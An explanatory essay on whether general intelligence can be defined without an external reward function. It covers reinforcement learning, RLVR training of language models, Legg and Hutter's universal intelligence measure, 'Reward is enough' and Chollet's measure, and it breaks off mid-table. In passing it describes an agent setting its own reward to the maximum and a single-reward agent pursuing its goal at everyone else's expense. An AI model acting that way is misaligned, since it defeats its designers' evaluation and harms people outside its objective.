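# General intelligence and external reward: whether one can be defined without the other, and whether today's AI systems are collections of narrow skills

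## What a reward is, and four uses of it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means competence across a wide and open range of tasks, rather than skill at one. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of a 2021 report from a Stanford University study, says the field has had two goals since its beginning: narrow AI, or systems that excel at specific tasks, and general AI, or systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. Many of the field's best-known systems learned from rewards. A reward is a number that rates what a system has just done. For example, a program learning the board game Go gets a high number for a win and a low one for a loss.

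A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step, with higher numbers meaning better. Someone has to decide the rule, and the reward is external if someone or something other than the agent does so. This raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can define general intelligence without an external reward function, and whether a system that needs a reward for each task can count as general. The second is whether today's AI systems, which developers train on very many rewarded tasks, are large collections of narrow skills that fill the gaps between known tasks, as some critics say. Both disputes are hard to follow unless it is clear what "reward" means, because people use the word for at least four different things.

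### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works with rewards. It divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which the agent acts on and observes. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

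Suppose a robot is in a maze. Its observation is the square it stands on, its actions are moves in the four directions, and its designer sets a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach the exit. Its policy is random at first, so it may need 200 steps to get out, for a total of −200. The learning algorithm then makes the moves that led to better totals more likely, and after many runs the robot takes the shortest route, say 14 steps, for a total of −14. Nobody showed the robot that route, and it received only rewards for the moves it made. In supervised learning, the other common method, every training example comes with the right answer.

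Small changes to the rule change the task. Suppose the designer pays +1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else. Now a slow escape earns exactly as much as a fast one, and the robot shows no improvement once it gets out at all. The usual repair is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

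With γ = 0.9, an exit on step 14 is worth about 0.25 and an exit on step 200 practically nothing.

How much can a single number express? Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what goals have to be like for it to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over possible histories of observations and actions, including gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the ordering exactly when it obeys five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

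- The ordering compares every pair of options.
- It contains no cycles.
- It does not change when one mixes both options with the same third option.
- Between a better and a worse outcome there is always a gamble exactly as good as any outcome in the middle.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that step. Some human goals violate these axioms. For example, someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare, rather than equally good, violates the first.

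The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists, but it does not require anyone to have written the function down or given the agent a number. A reward function may therefore perfectly describe the goals of a person who has never received a reward in the maze robot's sense. The link to intelligence comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's hypothesis can conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

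### How developers train a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. AI100 gives the example "I really enjoyed reading your...", which is more likely to end with "book" or "article" than with "coffee" or "bicycle". The model guesses, and the training program compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the model slightly. People don't need to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. In this respect, pretraining is closer to supervised learning than to the maze.

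Later, the model practices on tasks that a program can score. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call a practice task together with its scoring rule an "environment". *DéjàQ* (2026) applies the same loop to language models, with each token as an action, the text so far as the state, and the language model as the policy. The reward is 1 or 0. In mathematics a checker compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a very small example, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat, whose scoring rule fits on one line. The program extracts the final number from the model's solution to a school mathematics problem and awards 1.0 if it matches the correct number and 0.0 otherwise.

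When a whole page of reasoning is scored only 1 or 0, a common algorithm called GRPO gets more information from the score by having the model answer the same problem several times and comparing each answer with the rest of the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. Another term in the formula penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

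Developers usually fine-tune the model on worked examples between these two stages, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents RLVR as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses RLVR for the last stage of training because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in that stage, which avoided a learned reward model and its errors. But many instruction-following tasks have no single exact test, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes. For example, it is much harder for a program to check that a letter of condolence is tactful than to count its words.

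### Criterion, signal, instruction, drive

In the maze, one number is both the designer's standard of success and the thing that changes the robot, so these two uses of reward are easy to confuse. An *evaluation criterion* is the score an observer uses to judge an agent, whether or not the agent ever sees it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence uses reward this way, scoring an agent by the reward it would earn across many environments. A *training signal* consists of the numbers or examples that change a system while it learns.

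Much of the trouble with rewards in practice comes from a gap between criterion and signal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a designer writes a reward function with certain training situations in mind, so the function is only evidence of what the designer wants. A robot that reaches a type of terrain the designer never considered should interpret the function accordingly and act cautiously. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) expresses this gap in symbols. A true reward r* represents the designer's preferences over outcomes, but the agent does not know r* and optimises a proxy r̂ instead.

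An *instruction* is a goal that someone gives a finished system when using it, in words, examples or a formula. It need not involve a number or change the system. An *internal drive* is a quantity that the agent computes for itself and acts to increase, such as novelty or control over its surroundings.

A chess program that learns only from the results of its games uses reward purely as a training signal. It receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its designer deliberately gives no reward for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might collect pieces and lose the game. Once training ends, the rewards can stop and the program plays as well as before. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes this point about reinforcement learning in general: rewards shape what an agent learns and play no part in its performance afterwards. If spectators keep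 counting wins after training, the count is only a criterion for judging the program. The program takes no instructions, so a user cannot ask it to let a child win. It estimates how promising each position is and steers towards the better ones, which looks a little like a drive, but the estimates are forecasts of the reward it received in training.

An employee whose manager asks her to organise the moving of the company archive, a job she has never done, is in nearly the opposite position. She gets an instruction. The manager also has a criterion that he may never mention, such as that nobody should notice the move. Her salary is a reward in the everyday sense but a poor training signal, because she is paid the same whether she labels the boxes by year or by department. Corrections from a colleague would be a training signal, and her wish to do the job decently is a drive. She does not need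 to practise moving archives a few thousand times and get a score for each attempt.

A prompt to a language model is also an instruction. When a user asks the model to put a contract clause into plain English, it answers without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. If the prompt includes three sample clauses with their plain versions, the model may pick up the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means learning from the prompt or session without any change to the weights. Even a prompt that contains a scoring formula is still an instruction. The user's opinion of the answer is a criterion, and it becomes a training signal only if the developer collects such opinions and trains the next version on them.

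In a hungry animal, the uses of reward overlap. According to the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues review in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a bodily deficit such as hunger prompts the animal to act, and relief of the deficit reinforces whatever behaviour brought it about. On this theory, hunger is both a drive and the source of a training signal. The theory doesn't account for all motivation, since under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. A biologist judges the animal by a different standard, reproductive success, which the animal never observes.

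Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested how far the best drive can depart from the biologist's standard. They placed a simulated agent on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Their criterion was the agent's fitness, which rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn from each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared the fitness they reached. A reward that copied fitness, and so depended only on hunger, did very badly. The best one also penalised thirst, giving 0.04 less when the agent was hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry. Rewards that penalised thirst too heavily kept the agent well watered but lowered its fitness. This is a toy world with a simple learner, and it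 supports only the modest conclusion that an agent can do better by a criterion when it learns from something other than that criterion.

The same authors observe that every reward signal in an animal arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. But the animal did not necessarily set the rule for what is rewarded. A drive can operate inside the animal and still originate elsewhere, as with hunger, which evolution built in.

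### "It needs a reward for each task"

People sometimes argue against calling an AI system general on the ground that it needs a reward for each task. If "reward" means a criterion for evaluating success, this is true of everyone. Nobody can call the archive removal a success without some idea of what success would be, and the observer needs that standard whatever the agent is like.

If the reward is an instruction, the objection is that the system waits for someone to name the goal, as an employee does. Such a system may seem to lack initiative, but the range of things it can do once asked might be arbitrarily wide. If the reward is a drive, the objection is wrong to say "for each task", since the same hunger leads an animal to stalk, dig and remember where the food was last week. An agent may well need some drive to act unprompted, but it doesn't need a new one for each task.

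If the reward is a training signal, the objection is that before the system can do anything new, someone has to devise a scoring rule or gather examples, and then run another round of training. Such a system can do only what people have foreseen and found a way to score. AI100 noted in 2021 that human programmers usually define reward signals and that the signals are specific to one domain. Many ordinary tasks also lack exact checks, which restricts the system further. This is the only reading on which the objection obviously threatens generality. The objection fits the chess program, but whether it fits language models depends on what they can do beyond their training tasks, and so does the view that they are collections of narrow skills.

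### What a system can do, and what it can come to do

"General" also has two meanings. Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for his competence. In humans the two go together so closely that the difference rarely matters, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent. In AI, competence is routinely separated from learning, because a developer can release a trained system as fixed software that performs without learning further.

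General ability is how many kinds of task a system can do now, and general learning is how many it can learn to do. The two can differ widely, as they did with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Later programs in the same line needed less and less knowledge specific to Go, yet each trained player had mastered only its own game. In AI100's words, the method for producing the Go player "was general, but the Go player was not". Conversely, a system with fixed weights might handle a very wide range of jobs without ever adding a lasting skill. In-context learning falls between the two, since the system picks up something new for the length of a session while its weights stay fixed.

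Drexler defines general intelligence in terms of learning, as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He adds that the system that develops a capability need not be the one that ends up with it. On that view, a laboratory that can train a separate program for any task, given a scoring rule, has something general even if every program it releases is narrow. Dependence on reward therefore raises different questions about ability and learning. For ability, the question is whether the finished system can do tasks for which it never had a training signal. For learning, we need to know where the signal for a new task comes from and whether the learner can do without a person to supply it.

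## Defining intelligence as reward earned across many environments

One well-known attempt at a mathematical definition of general intelligence relies on reward throughout. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

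Legg and Hutter use reward to let the agent find out what its goal is. If a designer builds the goal in, the agent has only that one. People can be told their goal, but dogs and cats mostly can't, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language. They therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. A separate channel gives the agent a number indicating how good its current situation is, and the agent has to discover what makes the number go up.

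The observer evaluates the agent by its total reward, and the agent learns about the goal from the individual rewards, which take the place of an instruction. Legg and Hutter mention a drawback that animal researchers know well. An agent may score low because it could not solve the task, or only because it never worked out what the task was.

### The formula

In the formula, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, an agent does best by always guessing one head, which wins half the time, while guessing either zero or two wins a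 quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here V is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The formula multiplies V for each environment by a weight, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and adds up the results.

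K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe adds only about a thousandth of the agent's reward in it to the total.

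There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58. If simple environments have more weight, agents that bet on simple patterns will do well on average. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An intricate environment is still trivially easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

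The limit on total reward replaces the discount factor from the maze example. A fixed discount factor limits how far ahead it is worth planning, to about 20 steps when γ = 0.95. Legg and Hutter did not want such a limit in a universal definition because, whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They therefore dropped the discount and admitted only environments whose rewards add up to 1 or less. How much speed matters then depends on when each environment gives its rewards. Since the weights also add up to no more than 1, every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

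### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the measure on a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. A better agent keeps a table of which action has led to the most reward after each observation, follows it 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. This agent fails in an environment that rewards it only for doing the opposite of its last action, because it doesn't remember what that action was. An agent with a slightly longer memory succeeds there. Neither does well in an environment modeled on a playground slide, where sitting at the bottom earns a little at every step and climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which earns 16 times as much. To prefer climbing, an agent has to look two steps ahead.

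AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It starts by assigning a probability to every environment in E, with simpler environments getting higher probabilities. It updates these probabilities after each observation, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the environments that remain possible. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and even if one could, the calculation would be far too large to carry out.

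AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Better evidence for AIXI comes from theorems showing that its performance approaches the best possible in every environment where it is possible for a general agent to do so.

AIXI is a useful test case for the objection that a system cannot be general if it needs a reward for each task. Without rewards, AIXI would have no basis for choosing actions in any environment, yet by this measure no agent is more general. Someone still has to supply a reward in each environment, but nobody has to build or train a separate agent for it, because AIXI applies one fixed rule to the coin game, the slide and chess, and learns about each as it acts.

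### A specialist, a generalist and the choice of machine

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist agent earns the maximum reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

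The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. Environment A has about 62% of the total weight, so the generalist would have to earn more than about 0.62 in every environment to beat the specialist. Because the measure is a weighted sum, an agent can make up for any number of failures by doing very well in a simple environment.

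Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. It scores very badly, partly because it earns almost no reward outside chess and partly because chess is complicated. If the shortest description of the game took 500 bits, its weight in the score would be less than 10<sup>−150</sup>, and even perfect chess would add practically nothing to any agent's total. Most of the score comes from environments that very short programs can describe.

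The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own programming language. Another machine might make B slightly easier to describe than A, so that A has K = 3 and B has K = 2. The specialist's score then falls to 0.125 while the generalist's remains 0.244, so the ranking reverses even though the agents and environments are the same.

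Changing the reference machine can change the weights only by a limited factor. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so the change never adds more than the translator's length to a program. But with a translator of 100 bits, weights could still differ by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. It is also easy to make any reference machine favor chess, by altering it so that the one-bit program 0 describes chess and all the old programs work as before with a 1 in front. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most one half. A program that wins every game of chess and can do nothing else will score at least as high as any agent that always loses at chess, however capable that agent is otherwise.

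Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expected the effect to be minor for simple machines and highly capable agents. Legg and Veness (2011) tested part of this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. This automatically gives simple environments more weight, because each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program. They also ran each program twice, once with the sign of all rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

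Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as one would expect. The random agent scored lowest, then an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, then three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of tape symbols, swapped the positions of reward and observation on the tape, or allowed more computation.

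These are all small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. They also cite an earlier paper by Hibbard on the serious problems a badly chosen machine can cause. So the experiment gives some reason to think that a natural choice of machine will rank simple learning programs sensibly. But it does not show whether two quite different natural machines would agree, particularly about agents with very different strengths.

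These environments may not resemble anything we care about. When Legg and Veness looked at a sample, they found the environments produced by programs of fewer than five symbols dull, and many of those produced by programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. In a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm, and Legg and Veness suspect that the test's randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than humans. As a remedy, they consider a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that common real problems would have short programs. This would be sensible for most purposes, but someone would have to decide what to build into the machine, and the measure would then depend on that person's picture of the world.

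### Whether reward belongs in the agent

Some people object that rewards do not come from the environment. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain arises in her own nervous system. Legg and Hutter raise this objection and largely accept it. They write that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. A reward, in their view, is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans that interpretation happens inside the person. Perhaps reward should therefore be part of the agent.

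They answer that an agent with full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum and leave it there, much as a person might use drugs, and its score would then be meaningless. They agree that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that issues rewards based on the state of the environment. They include the goal system in the environment because this is simpler and makes no difference for their purpose.

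This reply seems right about where to draw the boundary, since "external" need only mean outside the part that makes decisions, and an animal's hunger circuits can be external in this sense. But it leaves open whether intelligence has anything to do with goals that someone else can set. Imagine a gifted mathematician who takes the test, finds the rewards boring and ignores them. She works out the laws of each environment for her own amusement, but her score may be no better than that of an agent that understood nothing. The measure combines the ability to reach goals with a willingness to pursue the tester's goals, so we can't tell from a low score which of the two is missing.

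Legg and Hutter allow that an agent could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective. They set this possibility aside, arguing that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That may be true of an agent with no goals, but the mathematician's notebooks would be ample evidence of her intelligence. We would need some standard of success to judge her, and we could take it from what she is trying to do. Agents would then be much harder to compare, because each would have a different standard. Still, the example suggests that a definition of intelligence needs an evaluation criterion but not an external reward.

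Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, goes further and holds that no number or list of numbers can capture intelligence. He treats skill at achieving goals as one measurable aspect of an intelligent system, alongside others such as joy, growth and choice.

### The No Free Lunch objection

The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Legg and Hutter attribute to David Wolpert, seems to rule out general intelligence. Roughly, it states that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average, because whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on others. Edmonds, among others, has argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible.

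For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, the rule "repeat the previous digit" is right half the time, and so is every other rule, including its opposite.

Now suppose that simple strings are more common, so that 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time and the other six each come up a twelfth of the time. The rule "repeat the previous digit" is then right two thirds of the time, and the opposite rule one third.

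Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems have equal weight, while their measure gives more weight to simple environments. They grant that someone might prove another theorem of this kind that limits how well any computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

I think the reply answers the theorem, but only by relying on the weights, which depend on the reference machine. No agent is better than others when all conceivable worlds count equally, so "general" has to mean general across some range of worlds in which certain regularities are common. Humans, too, do well in a world where objects persist and the recent past is a good guide to the near future, but would do badly in one where neither was true.

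### Many rewards for one agent

The measure covers infinitely many environments, each with its own reward function, and the agent starts without knowing which one it faces. A generally intelligent agent therefore need not be built to maximise any particular reward. A chess computer, by contrast, has a single goal, which its designers built in. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

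Nor does the definition restrict how an agent came to be what it is. Legg and Hutter place no limits on its internal workings, so an agent that had learned everything it knows from reading could take the test, and it would do well if it made good use of the rewards it then observed. Learning speed does count to some extent, since an agent that takes a long time to understand an environment misses rewards in the meantime. (François Chollet, by contrast, puts the efficiency of learning new skills at the centre of his definition.)

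The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table, and he argued that it would have no intelligence despite behaving as if it did. Legg and Hutter disagree, because their definition ignores an agent's internal workings. They would count a table of precomputed answers as highly intelligent if it earned high rewards across a wide range of environments, however inefficient it was.

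On their definition, then, a system could be a collection of narrow skills and also be generally intelligent, if the collection covers enough. They do criticise testing machines with IQ tests, because a program might consist of separate routines for number sequences, analogies and shape puzzles, and be "next to useless" for anything else. Their complaint is that IQ tests sample too few kinds of problem to expose such a program, not that it uses separate routines.

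### What a single number can express

Legg and Hutter assume that reward can represent any goal worth testing. This assumption is close to the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues give five axioms that describe which goals a reward can express if it depends only on the latest step.

In one environment, an agent that observes nothing has two buttons, "up" and "down", and succeeds only if it alternates between them. A designer might try to express this goal with a reward that depends only on the current button, a for "up" and b for "down". If a and b differ, always pressing the button with the larger reward earns more than alternating, and if they are equal, every policy earns the same. So no values of a and b make alternation better than every other policy.

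The goal violates the axiom about time, under which adding the same first step to two histories can only scale the preference between them. The two buttons are equally good at the start, so there is no preference to scale, but after pressing "up" the agent should prefer "down". A reward can express a goal only if it can depend on whatever the goal depends on, so the remedy is to let the agent observe its previous action or, as Legg and Hutter do, to let the reward depend on the whole history.

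Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* that intelligence involves balancing conflicting objectives, as an animal does with hunger, thirst, pain and social norms. A scalar reward is a single number, so several objectives are usually combined into a weighted sum. They point out that this sum limits the solutions an agent can find, and they recommend vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective.

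Suppose a delivery robot can choose among three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. The robot's owner wants a reasonable amount of both, so she would choose the third route. But if the robot maximizes a weighted average of the two scores, it will never take that route, because whatever the weights, the third route gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5.

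The owner could still express her wish in a single number by rewarding the robot according to the lower of the two scores. The balanced route would then earn 4 and the others nothing. So the example is an argument against weighted sums, and Vamplew and colleagues go too far if they mean that no single number could express her wish. Their argument about changes of mind is stronger. If the owner later decides that speed matters more, a robot that has kept separate records for speed and safety can work out a new policy from what it already knows, while one that has learned only from the combined number may have to start learning again. This is a substantial disadvantage for an agent that is supposed to be general.

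### One reward, many abilities

The measure uses many rewards to test for intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), a DeepMind paper, is instead about how intelligence arises. It argues that pursuing a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment produces the abilities we associate with intelligence. This goes beyond Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns only what rewards can represent.

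The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that seeks only to minimise hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this one goal. "Reward is enough" also suggests that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to navigate to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

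Silver and colleagues claim that an agent pursuing a single reward develops abilities that nobody aimed at. The claim would be trivial if designers could pick a separate reward for each ability, since some reward can be found for any behaviour. On this view, general intelligence does not require a collection of environments with a reward for each. An animal forages, fights and flees during one continuous life, and these are subgoals of a single overall reward. If Silver and colleagues are right, the objection that each task needs its own reward does not apply to an agent that learns in a rich enough world.

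Silver and colleagues cite as evidence AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned Go only from winning and losing. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero developed all of these together, including openings that were new to human players. The same algorithm, applied to chess, developed the different abilities that chess requires. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world. They also offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they call it a conjecture that general intelligence could be built this way.

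Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to a medical candidate's explanation, in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

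The charge is fair if "intelligence" means nothing more than success at maximising reward. But the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, such as memory and language, can be described without mentioning reward, and whether a pebble collector would acquire them is a factual question. It might instead find a good beach and keep collecting pebbles there. The bigger problem is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If an agent failed to develop language, defenders of the hypothesis could answer that the environment was too simple or the learning algorithm too weak, and Silver and colleagues do say that a good agent might need algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

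Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among options that already exist. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game, a way of representing the board, and a method for searching through possible moves, although its makers said it had started from a blank slate. People had already reduced Go to a problem that a computer could solve by adjusting numbers. Roitblat holds that a general intelligence would have to devise its own way of representing each new kind of problem.

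A reader commented on the article that nobody in this debate really believes in a blank slate, and that evolution produced the innate machinery of brains by selection. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle has no time to learn about lions. A fixed set of basic actions is less restrictive than it sounds, because an agent can combine them in sequences that nobody planned, as the robot did in the maze. Still, Roitblat is right that AlphaZero is weak evidence for the general claim, because human designers had done much of the work before it received its first reward.

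Vamplew and colleagues also consider what designers should provide, but for agents with conflicting objectives. They concede that an agent with one scalar reward might in theory develop several internal objectives by itself, but they think it more practical to design the agent with several from the start, so this disagreement is mainly about engineering. They worry more about safety, and find the pebble collector alarmingly similar to the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips without limit, at everyone else's expense. A highly capable agent with a single reward would have no reason to respect anything the reward leaves out. They would prefer a system that learns good policies for many possible weightings of its objectives, with an overseer who reviews the results and adjusts the choice of policy. None of this counts against the claim that one reward could produce general intelligence,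 and the danger they describe is greatest if that claim is true.

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about which process maximises reward. One can describe natural selection as maximising reproductive success, and it has produced human intelligence. If "reward is enough" means only this, it is true but not very informative. The more interesting claim is that a single agent could become intelligent by learning from reward during its lifetime. Silver and colleagues invoke both processes. They suggest that selection for fitness may explain a baby's brain, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how it develops into an adult's.

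Learning within a lifetime seems to need more than reward, however. Suppose an accountant loses pay whenever her books show a loss. She could avoid this by improving the business or by misreading the books. If the same reward shaped both her decisions and her perception of the figures, it would encourage the misreading, at least until the business collapsed. A learner can avoid this problem if something other than reward corrects its picture of the world, such as comparing its predictions with what it then observes.

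Silver and colleagues allow for such additional signals, as long as they help the agent earn more reward in the end. This makes their position more plausible but weaker than the title suggests, because reward is then the criterion for judging the agent and only one of several training signals. But they insisted in 2021 that prediction alone could not be enough, since it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions. They also argued that learning from human data would tend to confine a system to what humans already do.

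## Defining intelligence by learning, adaptation or prediction

Many definitions of intelligence never mention reward. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Roger Schank's "Intelligence means getting better over time" and another that defines intelligence as the ability to process information "properly" in a complex environment. Neither requires a numerical reward, but "better" and "properly" imply a standard that somebody has to choose. The same issue arises with more careful definitions, which may avoid an outside standard or only make it less obvious.

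### Skill relative to practice

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This inference fails for a chess program, because its designers may have written the strategy into it or trained it on a huge number of games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that designers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The skill is then a product of the designers' intelligence, not the program's.

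Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are what the learner knows before it starts to practice. In his formal version, each task presents situations and has a scoring function that rates the responses. The learner writes a "skill program", a set of instructions for responding to situations in that task. During training it receives feedback and can rewrite the program after each situation. During evaluation the final program faces new situations without the learner's help, and its average total score is its skill. The learner's intelligence is

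$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\Big]$$

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω is the value of solving it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the learner to that level, each multiplied by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses credit. The other three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

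- P, the priors, is the share of that solution that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- E, the experience, is the amount of relevant information that training provides and that is still new to the learner.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has both the learner's initial state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

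Chollet uses points on a line to illustrate how the simplest rule that fits past data can generalise poorly. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". But the next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly, although that program is longer.

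Suppose three players end up equally good at a card game, and that θ and ω are both 1. Each game contains information worth 3% of the solution to a player who has not yet absorbed it. One player needs ten games, another needs a hundred, and the third is a program whose designers built in the winning strategy.

| Player | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
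| Fast learner, 10 games | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner, 100 games | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Program with built-in strategy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

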